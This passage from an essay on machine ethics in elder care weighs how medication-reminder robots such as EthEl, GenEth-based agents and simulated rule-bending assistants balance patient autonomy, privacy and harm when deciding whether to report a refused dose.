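The criticism is most convincing about the stage before EthEl applies its rule, when a nurse might notice that the patient is feverish, frightened or half asleep. EthEl's rule can use such facts only after someone has converted them into duty levels, and none of its inputs concerns how the patient feels.

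In the Andersons' defense, they wanted a rule that gives the right answer, and it does not have to imitate how people reach that answer. A four-clause rule is also much easier to check than a model of a whole mind. The moral version of LIDA was not yet fully implemented when Pontier and Hoorn wrote in 2012, so it had provided no evidence that a richer model would treat a patient better.

### Whether to give a machine the decision at all

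In 2018 the ethicists Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins questioned the project of building machines that make moral decisions. They examined six reasons for it: that such machines are inevitable, that they would prevent harm, that the public needs to trust machines, that they would prevent immoral use, that they would reason better than people, and that building them would teach us about morality. Eight authors, including both Andersons, replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019).

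The critics distinguished between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. Their example was Corti, a system that listens to emergency calls and advises a human on the risk that the caller is having a heart attack. The situation is a matter of life and death, but the human makes the decision. On this view, a machine can work in a hospital without needing ethics of its own.

The Andersons accepted the distinction. They replied that they had foreseen people developing machines whose actions matter ethically, and that these machines would need ethics, but that they had never claimed ethical machines were inevitable. They also repeated that humans should stay in the loop in some cases, such as when there is no agreement on the ethics.

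EthEl shows why it can be hard to keep a machine from making moral decisions. A reminder system modeled on Corti would avoid them by reporting every missed dose to a nurse and letting her decide what to do, but she would then learn about even a skipped painkiller. To protect the patient's privacy, EthEl does not report trivial refusals, so it has to decide which refusals are trivial. The other way to avoid that decision is to remind the patient and never tell anyone, which protects privacy completely but does not help a patient who is too confused to respond.

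The reply did not take a single position on what to build. In it, Winfield remained skeptical that using artificial moral agents in the real world was wise. Adam Poulsen, of Charles Sturt University in Australia, favored them in health care because a robot with ethical reasoning could adapt to an individual patient's values. This argument gives EthEl little support, since EthEl treats all patients alike if their doctors enter the same figures. Sharkey had concluded in 2017 that keeping robots out of situations that demand moral competence was more responsible than continuing to try to give them that competence.

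### The patient's reasons and changing abilities

A patient may refuse a tablet because it makes her faint. EthEl's inputs include the harm of missing the medication and the good of taking it, but not the harm of taking it. The doctor can allow for known side effects by entering a lower benefit. But if the side effect is new, the figures are wrong and only the patient knows it. EthEl would then treat her refusal as increasingly harmful to her health, even though it may be protecting her.

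Even accurate medical figures can leave out what the patient cares about. Lucas and Comstock imagined a hospice patient deciding whether to take morphine. Some of the family worry that it will dull the patient's mind, and others think relief from pain and fear matters more. If the patient refuses in order to keep a clear head, a doctor who rates the pain relief as a significant benefit has valued it differently from the patient. EthEl would use the doctor's value, whereas a nurse could quickly ask the patient about this.

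The assumption of competence is also doubtful for the people EthEl was meant to serve. According to Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over have mild cognitive impairment, a decline beyond what is normal for their age. Many can still make their own medical decisions, but some will lose the ability, and others may be clear in the morning and confused in the evening. Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey pointed out in *Granny and the robots* that nobody can assume an old person's abilities will stay at a particular level.

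The 2010 article describes a competent adult, but EthEl's fixed autonomy level better suits a confused patient whose judgment is in doubt.

The Sharkeys described a smart home that its designers had adapted to one man with dementia. The designers kept detailed records of his behavior and consulted his daughter and care workers. If he went near the apartment door at night, a recording of his daughter's voice encouraged him to go back to bed. If he left anyway, the system alerted staff in the building. It also turned off the cooker or the taps if he left them on, but he could override this. He slept better and his continence improved. Much like EthEl, the system prompted first and then alerted someone, but people who knew the man decided when each should happen. One man's experience cannot show how well this would work for others, and such consultation takes far more effort than entering five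 numbers.

### Consent to being reported

Tom Sorell of the University of Warwick and Heather Draper of the University of Birmingham made the most direct case against EthEl's last step, though they were not writing about EthEl. Their 2014 paper, *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, set out an ethical framework for Care-O-bot, a home robot in a European research project. The robot's intended users were frail or isolated but had nearly complete cognitive function, so they resembled the patient the Andersons assumed.

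Sorell and Draper started from the view that an older person is as much an adult as a younger one. They argued that nobody reports a forgetful 45-year-old for skipping a tablet, and that age alone is no reason to treat a competent 80-year-old differently. They concluded that medication sensors might alert the user rather than a remote carer. The user could then choose whether to take the tablets. In their view, robots should not normally pass information about their users to outsiders without permission.

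They also held that autonomy should normally outrank safety, even if the resulting harm is more than minor, as long as it is tolerable and survivable. Their example was an older person who would rather be bruised for a week than stay seated or use a walker. A robot might prompt her to use the walker, but she should be able to turn the prompts off.

EthEl's rule has a much lower threshold for interference, since any preventable harm is enough, whether a week of discomfort or a stroke. If skipping a medication would do only some harm, EthEl would eventually report the patient, while Sorell and Draper would leave her alone. The two positions are closer when the harm is severe, because Sorell and Draper allowed that a threat to life or physical well-being can outweigh autonomy. They thought a robot should sometimes report a fall against the user's wishes, and should refuse a user who asks it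 to drop her from a balcony, because it could not normally tell whether the request was competent and autonomous. EthEl also cannot tell whether a patient's refusal of medication is competent and autonomous, which is the best argument for letting it report a dangerous refusal.

The Andersons argue that machines should not act autonomously where ethicists disagree. Ethicists disagree about reporting a competent patient, so by the Andersons' own restriction, EthEl should not decide to report one. The Andersons could reply that EthEl hands a difficult case to a human by notifying the doctor. The doctor does then decide about treatment, but the e-mail has already disclosed the patient's refusal, which the doctor cannot undo.

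The Andersons later gave more weight to this intrusion. In slides about a later robot, Anderson and Anderson (2017) scored notifying someone at −2 for respect for autonomy, warning the patient at −1 and reminding her at 0. Under EthEl's rule, notifying could never happen unless it had the same autonomy level as reminding.

Asking for consent would be simpler than changing the scores. When the robot arrives, the patient could say whether it may contact the doctor, and about which medications. The Sharkeys suggested that a robot should always ask permission before it starts monitoring and show clearly when it is doing so. Consent given once has limits, since a person with Alzheimer's disease may forget that the robot is watching. Still, a competent patient who has agreed to the e-mails has much less reason to object when one is sent.

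The question now applies to products as well as prototypes. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger, 2026) describes ElliQ, a companion robot that can track a user's medications and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell. Together these abilities come close to what EthEl was supposed to do, and users need to know which facts the robot will pass on.

### Wider worries about robots in elder care

*Granny and the robots* lists six concerns:

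- less human contact;
- a stronger feeling of being treated as an object and losing control;
- loss of privacy;
- loss of personal liberty;
- deception and infantilization;
- uncertainty about when older people should be allowed to control robots.

EthEl's three duties cover part of this list. Respect for autonomy limits how often the robot intrudes, and since EthEl cannot restrain anyone, it threatens liberty less than a robot that locks doors. The most serious omission is human contact. A nurse who brings a tablet may also stay to talk, which for some patients is one of the day's few conversations. If Nao brought the tablet instead, the duty levels would not reflect the loss of that contact, and EthEl could follow its principle perfectly while the patient became lonelier.

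The Sharkeys cited evidence that this kind of loss can affect health. In a study of 2,513 Japanese-American men, those whose social engagement decreased between midlife and late life had a higher risk of dementia. In another study, of 823 older people in Chicago, lonelier participants were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. Neither study involved robots, and early dementia may itself make people withdraw, so the findings do not show that a medication robot would harm anyone. They do suggest that a care home should not treat the nurse's saved time as purely a benefit.

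The Sharkeys did not want to ban such robots. They cited a hospital patient, almost in tears, who had spent an hour and a half asking for a urine bottle while busy staff planned simply to change the sheets. A machine he controlled could have spared him that. The Sharkeys thought the effects of robots depended on how people used them, and recommended guidelines, for instance on how long a person may be left alone with one. EthEl's principle could not replace such guidelines, because it applies only after someone has decided that a robot should do the job.

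### A settled refusal

Consider a retired teacher who takes the heart medication from the earlier example, where a missed dose could cause severe harm. After months of thought she has decided to stop. She understands the risk and has discussed it with her doctor. She is not depressed, short of money or under pressure from anyone. By the Andersons' own conditions, her refusal is fully autonomous. On the first morning without the tablet, the robot's behavior depends on how one reads the rule:

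| Reading of the rule | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Learned rule, with +2 for leaving her alone because her refusal is fully autonomous | Stays silent, whatever the harm |
| Learned rule, with the +1 that EthEl needs in order to give anyone reminders | Reminds her at 11:00 and e-mails the doctor at 14:00 |
| The 2010 wording, taken literally | Challenges her refusal, because silence would fail to prevent harm |
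| Learned rule, with +1 for leaving her alone but −2 for notifying | Reminds her every three hours and never e-mails the doctor |

The Andersons' verdict on the religious patient supports silence, since that refusal was also fully autonomous and dangerous. A robot that used +1 for the teacher would violate the clearest part of the principle every day, even though its arithmetic would be correct. The fourth reading protects her privacy but lets the robot nag her indefinitely, which also shows her little respect.

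HedonMed's decision would depend on how happy she would be with and without the medication. If it expected her to be much better off taking the tablets, it might override her, although it would weigh her distress at losing control against doing so. Sorell and Draper's framework points toward leaving her alone. It allows an exception for threats to life, but her doctor has already discussed the decision with her, so there is no doubt about her competence like the one that justified refusing the balcony request.

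In practice, the doctor could solve the problem by deleting the medication from the robot's schedule. The doctor could also set the medication's maximum harm and benefit to zero, but that would mean entering false medical information to express a moral judgment. In both cases, a human has recognized that the refusal is autonomous and has kept the robot from acting on it.

A better design would let the doctor record that a refusal is fully autonomous. The first e-mail about an unexplained refusal would prompt a conversation, and if the patient had made a considered decision, the doctor would change the level for leaving her alone from +1 to +2. EthEl would then stay silent without any change to the clauses of its learned rule. But the silence would last until the doctor changed the level back, so if the teacher changed her mind in the spring and then forgot a dose, EthEl might not remind her.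 A switch she could use herself, like the one Sorell and Draper proposed for walking-frame prompts, would let her restore the reminders as soon as she wanted them.

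## Work on refused medication after the demonstration, 2011 to 2026

The Andersons chose EthEl's three duties and the scale from −2 to +2 before any machine learning took place. By 2011 they wanted a machine to learn the duties too. In *GenEth* (2014), they presented a program that does this through a dialogue with an ethicist.

### Learning the duties as well as the rule

An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions into GenEth, then describes some cases. For each case, the ethicist names the features that matter, such as harm or respect for autonomy, gives each one a level and picks the right action. GenEth turns each feature into a duty to maximize it if it is present in the right action, or to minimize it if it is present in the wrong one. The program then learns its clauses much as MedEthEx did.

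GenEth also derives the scale from the cases. Anderson and Anderson illustrated this with a car that can take control from its driver. Levels from −1 to +1 were enough for the first three cases. In the fourth, the driver was alone, with a bale of hay ahead and no way to change lanes. The driver started to brake, although a vehicle close behind would hit the car if it braked suddenly. The ethicist wanted the car to take over and rated the prevention of harm at 2, so GenEth extended the scale for that duty.

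GenEth also detects contradictions, in which two cases have the same features at the same levels but opposite answers. The ethicist then has to add a feature or use a wider scale. MedEthEx's two antibiotic cases would have looked identical to GenEth if an ethicist had given both refusals an autonomy level of +1, even though the doctor should try to persuade the frightened man and accept the religious man's refusal. The ethicist could resolve this contradiction by raising the religious refusal to +2 or adding a feature for irrational fear. However, GenEth compares only cases that someone has entered, so it would not prompt the ethicist to make this distinction if nobody had entered the religious patient's case.

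### A new rule for notifying the overseer

The ethicist who used GenEth for medication reminding apparently never needed that distinction. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, reported three duties for this task, with different scales: −1 to +1 for minimizing harm, −2 to +2 for maximizing benefit and −1 to +1 for respecting autonomy. Under the new rule, notifying the overseer is preferable to not notifying if:

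- Δharm ≥ 1, or
- Δbenefit ≥ 3, or
- Δharm ≥ −1, Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1.

Here Δharm is the differential for the duty to minimize harm, so it is positive when notifying prevents more harm than staying silent.

Anderson and Anderson worked through a case in which refusing medication would lead to harm. Notifying has a value of +1 for minimizing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, and not notifying has the reverse. Subtracting the second pair of values from the first gives differentials of +2 for minimizing harm and −2 for respecting autonomy. The robot should notify because the differential for minimizing harm is at least 1.

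The new rule applies the same thresholds to every patient, 1 for harm and 3 for benefit, which are the ones EthEl's rule came down to when all patients had the same autonomy level. It cannot have a clause for accepting a fully autonomous refusal whatever the harm, because that clause needs an autonomy differential of 3 and the new scale allows only 2. The robot would report a patient who refuses on religious grounds on the same terms as one who is merely frightened. A doctor could no longer protect a considered refusal by raising a single level from +1 to +2, as the old clauses allowed.

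The new rule arguably describes a reminder robot more accurately, since EthEl never had the information it needed to recognize a fully autonomous refusal. But the rule no longer includes the Andersons' clearest verdict in favor of the patient.

The same paper also describes a longer day for the imagined EthEl of the 2010 article. Nobody refused anything in the 2010 version, but here a resident who is busy talking tells the robot that he will take his medication later. The medication only makes him more comfortable, so the robot accepts the delay and continues its rounds. It reminds him again when, according to his doctor, he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medication. When he ignores the robot, it explains why it cannot accept another postponement. He still does not agree, so it informs a nurse.

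This sequence is gentler than the linear calculation for the 2008 program because the resident gets a second reminder and an explanation before anyone else hears about his refusal.

### How often ethicists agreed with the rules

The Andersons had judged MedEthEx's answers themselves. For GenEth they also asked other ethicists. They called this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal for testing machine intelligence. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) reports that five ethicists, including the project's own, answered 28 multiple-choice questions about which action was right. The questions came from four domains: medication reminding, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. GenEth had learned from about 60% of the cases, and the rest were new to it.

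The five ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. The project's ethicist agreed on all 28 questions, while the other four disagreed on three, three, four and seven. All five agreed with the system on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

Excluding the project's ethicist, the agreement is 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. Many of these answers concerned training cases, which the rules fit by design, but they are still useful because the four outsiders had not supplied the verdicts. Their agreement is some evidence for the consensus the Andersons had assumed, though four people are too few to establish what ethicists in general think.

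The ethicists disagreed with the system most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who had refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson commented that an autonomous system was less likely to work in such an ethically sensitive domain. The 2010 Nao, however, used a rule learned from that dilemma. The ethicists agreed more clearly with the system about medication reminding, but those questions tested GenEth's newer rule. This result supports the 2010 robot only indirectly, to the extent that the old and new rules give the same answers when every patient has the same autonomy level.

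The ethicists also read descriptions of cases and did not watch a robot, so their answers are no evidence that Nao could find a patient or recognize a refusal. Anderson and Anderson expected more agreement if they reworded the questions to emphasize the ethical features more. That might clear up misunderstandings, but it would also make the test easier by pointing out what matters in a refusal, which a nurse with a real patient has to notice for herself.

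### Six actions and seven duties

With Vincent Berenz, the Andersons built an eldercare robot with a wider range of tasks. Anderson and colleagues ran it both in simulation and on a physical robot. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, list what it can do:

- charge its battery;
- remind the patient to take a medication and bring it;
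- engage a patient who has not moved for a certain time;
- warn the patient that it will notify the overseer;
- notify the overseer;
- return to a waiting position and seek a task.

The robot reduces its surroundings to ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery", "reminded", "refused medication", "warned" and "ignored warning". A decision tree, derived from examples that the project's ethicist provided, then converts these into a duty level for each action and each duty. The robot uses its principle to compare the actions in pairs, sorts them and carries out the top one.

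In slides from 2017, Anderson and colleagues gave the levels for a situation in which the robot should remind the patient:

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Honor commitments | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Maximize good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
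| Minimize harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimize non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only reminding honors the robot's commitments, presumably because the robot has undertaken to give the reminder on time. Warning and notifying have the same levels for every duty except respect for autonomy, where warning has −1 and notifying has −2. With these levels, a robot following a sensible principle would never notify, since warning is just as good in every other respect and intrudes less.

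If the patient refuses, the perceptions change and the decision tree produces new levels. From the conditions that Liao and colleagues give for each action, a refusal should proceed like this:

1. The medication is due, and the robot reminds the patient.
2. The patient refuses. "Reminded" and "refused medication" are now true, "warned" is still false, and the robot warns her that it will notify the overseer.
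3. She does not respond positively. "Warned" and "ignored warning" are now true, and the robot notifies the overseer.

The third step happens only if the tree gives notifying an advantage on another duty that is large enough, under the principle, to outweigh the extra point of autonomy. That duty is most likely minimizing harm, because a second warning is unlikely to work on someone who has just ignored the first.

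EthEl could only remind the patient, notify the overseer or wait, so the overseer might learn of a refusal before the patient knew that the robot would report it. If the robot warns her first, she can take the tablet, or phone the doctor and explain herself before the report is made. The warning still does not give her a right of consent, because she cannot tell the robot not to report her.

Notifying is 2 worse for autonomy than leaving the patient alone in both EthEl and the later table. In EthEl, notifying scored −1 and leaving the patient alone scored +1. In the later table, notifying scores −2, and the robot leaves the patient alone by seeking another task, which scores 0. The bigger change is to reminding, which has gone from −1 to 0 and so no longer counts against autonomy.

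The robot's perception of a refusal is as crude as before. "Refused medication" is either true or false, so "not until I've finished my tea" may produce the same perception as a refusal the patient decided on after months of thought.

### Explaining why the robot chose an action

The Andersons had wanted an explicit principle mainly so that a machine could justify its actions. Eight years after the Nao demonstration, Liao and colleagues acknowledged that the current version of the seven-duty robot "cannot provide explanations about why an action is taken". The principle was explicit, but the links from perceptions to duty levels were implicit in the decision tree, and the robot could not present the clause that decided a comparison or the case behind it.

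To fix this, Liao and colleagues translated the robot's decision into a set of arguments that can attack one another. For example, the argument for notifying the overseer assumes that the ethical consequences of notifying are acceptable. If a warning is preferable under the principle, the argument for warning attacks that assumption. The robot should take the action whose argument is undefeated, and the arguments that defeated the alternatives serve as its explanation. A patient could then learn that the robot warned her instead of calling the doctor because a warning interfered less with her freedom.

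The same method can handle conflicting information. Liao and colleagues used the standard example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists, while Republicans usually are not. A medication robot would face a similar conflict if a patient said she had taken her tablet but the robot could see it on the table. Under the most cautious way of evaluating the arguments, the robot would accept neither conclusion until it knew more.

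### A patient who says yes and does not take the tablet

That conflict between what a patient says and does is the subject of a simulation by two researchers at University College Dublin. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, called it the Medication Dilemma and took it from the Andersons' work. A simulated robot reminds a simulated resident to take a medication. The resident postpones once and then acknowledges the reminder, but the robot detects that he has not taken the medication. It can now:

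- report the incident to an off-site care worker immediately;
- record it and reset the timer;
- remind the resident again.

Recording a refusal respects the resident's choice more than reporting it does, but a care worker reviews the records several times a week, so the choice does not stay secret.

The robot has two fixed rules. It must obey the resident's instructions, and it must report a resident who acknowledges a reminder without taking the medication. If it followed the second rule strictly, it would report a skipped painkiller as quickly as skipped insulin. Ramanayake and Nallur therefore allowed the robot to bend its rules for the resident's good if an expert would approve and doing so fits the robot's "character". They drew on virtue ethics, which evaluates people mainly by their character and holds that they learn to act well by observing good examples.

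The expert opinions came from a practitioner with more than ten years' experience in care facilities. The program stores the practitioner's verdicts on particular cases and, for a new situation, consults the three most similar ones. The character consists of three settings: how much the robot values autonomy, how much it values well-being and how much risk it will take. The robot evaluates each possible action as follows:

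| Do the rules allow the action? | Does the expert approve? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| No | No | Unacceptable |
| No | Yes | Acceptable only if the effects on both values and the risk are within the limits of the robot's character |
| Yes | No | Acceptable unless it does too much damage to the value the expert was concerned about, or carries too much risk |

Ramanayake and Nallur scored autonomy on a scale from −1 to 1. Obeying an instruction scores 1, recording an incident 0.5, reporting it −0.7 and physically restraining the resident −1. Each follow-up reminder scores 0.1 lower than the one before, so the third scores −0.3 and the seventh would score −0.7, the same as reporting an incident. EthEl had no penalty that increased with each reminder.

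The well-being score depends on how important the medication is and how many doses the resident has already missed. The program also counts each follow-up as a fraction of a missed dose, so the situation gradually worsens with delay, much as it does over time in EthEl.

### What the four simulated robots did

The experiment had six cases. The medication was a painkiller, a blood pressure drug or insulin, and the resident had previously missed either no doses or two. In every run he kept postponing and acknowledging reminders without taking anything. Four robots differed only in their character:

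| Medication and doses already missed | Autonomy first, cautious | Autonomy first, risk-tolerant | Moderate on all settings | Well-being first, risk-tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, none | Keeps reminding | Records after two follow-ups | Records after two follow-ups | Reports after the second broken promise |
| Blood pressure drug, none | Follows up first | Follows up, then reports | Follows up first | Reports after the first broken promise |
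| Insulin, none | Reports after the first broken promise | The same | The same | The same |
| Painkiller, two | Keeps reminding | Records after one follow-up | Keeps reminding | Reports after the first broken promise |
| Blood pressure drug, two | Reports after the first broken promise | The same | The same | The same |
| Insulin, two | Reports after the first broken promise | The same | The same | The same |

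The robot's character setting made no difference when a missed dose could be fatal, or when the resident had already missed two doses of the blood pressure drug. In these cases the practitioner wanted an immediate report and the rules required one, and no character setting could override both together. This protects the resident from a badly chosen setting, but even a robot set to favor autonomy most would report someone who had deliberately stopped taking insulin.

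The painkiller cases were harder. When the resident had already missed two doses, the practitioner favored recording the incident. The moderate robot, which compromised between well-being and autonomy, ruled out recording because it reduced well-being too much and reporting because it reduced autonomy too much, so it could only keep reminding him.

Two ethicists rated each robot in each case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Their 48 ratings averaged about 4.1. The only rating below 3 was a 2 for the moderate robot's endless reminders. The risk-tolerant robot that put autonomy first had the highest average, at 4.3, and its cautious counterpart had the lowest, at 3.9. With only two raters, such small differences mean little.

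The ratings are also hard to interpret because the ethicists considered each robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion. A robot could be rated highly for acting consistently with a character that should never have been chosen. In the first painkiller case, the moderate robot only recorded the matter and the well-being robot reported it, yet their ratings were similar. One ethicist gave both autonomy-first robots only a 3 for reporting the missed blood pressure doses, explaining that such robots should have favored autonomy even against the expert's opinion.

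Ramanayake and Nallur wanted adjustable characters because people in different places expect different behavior from the same robot. In their example, one care facility wants its robots to promote autonomy, and another wants this only when the risk is minimal. The Andersons, by contrast, relied on ethicists agreeing about how a machine should treat anyone in a given situation. Local settings avoid the need for such agreement, but they make a resident's privacy depend on where she lives. If the facility chooses the character, a resident who moves to another facility could find that her new robot reports a skipped painkiller that her old one would only have recorded.

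The simulation has no setting for the resident's reasons for missing a dose either. When the robot merely records a missed dose, the positive autonomy score rests on the assumption that the resident meant to miss it. The score is the same when a forgetful resident says "yes, yes" and returns to the television. Ramanayake and Nallur described their model as deliberately simplified and not intended for real-world use.

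### Whether bending the rules helps

All four medication robots could bend their rules, so the experiment did not compare rule bending with a simpler design. Ramanayake and Nallur had made such a comparison in an earlier simulation about privacy, in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*. In the simulation, a robot follows a resident around the house to record daily activities. The resident tells it not to follow her into the bathroom, where she normally spends about ten minutes. They tested a robot that always followed its rules, one that added up the effects on different values, and one that could bend its rules.

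When the resident never came out, the strict robot waited outside indefinitely. The robot that added up values went in after about two and a quarter hours of simulated time, and the rule-bending robot went in after about 21 minutes. But when she was just slow and stayed for 20 minutes, the rule-bending robot again went in, violating her privacy unnecessarily, while the other two correctly stayed outside.

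Both results depend on Ramanayake and Nallur's settings. They gave the rule-bending robot a strong preference for well-being over autonomy and deliberately left gaps in the rules, which set no limit on how long the resident could safely stay in the bathroom. One extra rule about time would have let the strict robot help her. For medication, EthEl's learned rule already makes some of the exceptions that the Dublin robot can make only by bending its rules, since it never requires a report about a mild painkiller.

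### Companion robots built on language models

Intuition Robotics designed the companion robot ElliQ for socially isolated older people who live alone. ElliQ can track medications and notify a caregiver if its user feels unwell. It uses a different technology, large language models, to talk with its user, and can detect that she is present and start a conversation.

Unlike the 2010 Nao, a robot of this kind could respond to the reason for a refusal. If a user said that yesterday's tablet had made her dizzy, the language model could ask when the dizziness began and suggest that she call her doctor before taking another. But its response can vary with how she phrases the refusal, and the model has no short list of thresholds that a doctor could check. A maker could get both advantages by using the language model for the conversation and a separate rule like EthEl's to decide whether to notify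 someone.

The reason for notifying the doctor also matters. A person who stops taking a heart medication may feel well for hours. In the earlier example, EthEl would e-mail the doctor well before the severe harm was expected. A robot that waited until the user felt unwell might notify the doctor too late to prevent that harm, but it would also go longer without interfering in a decision that a competent user had every right to make.
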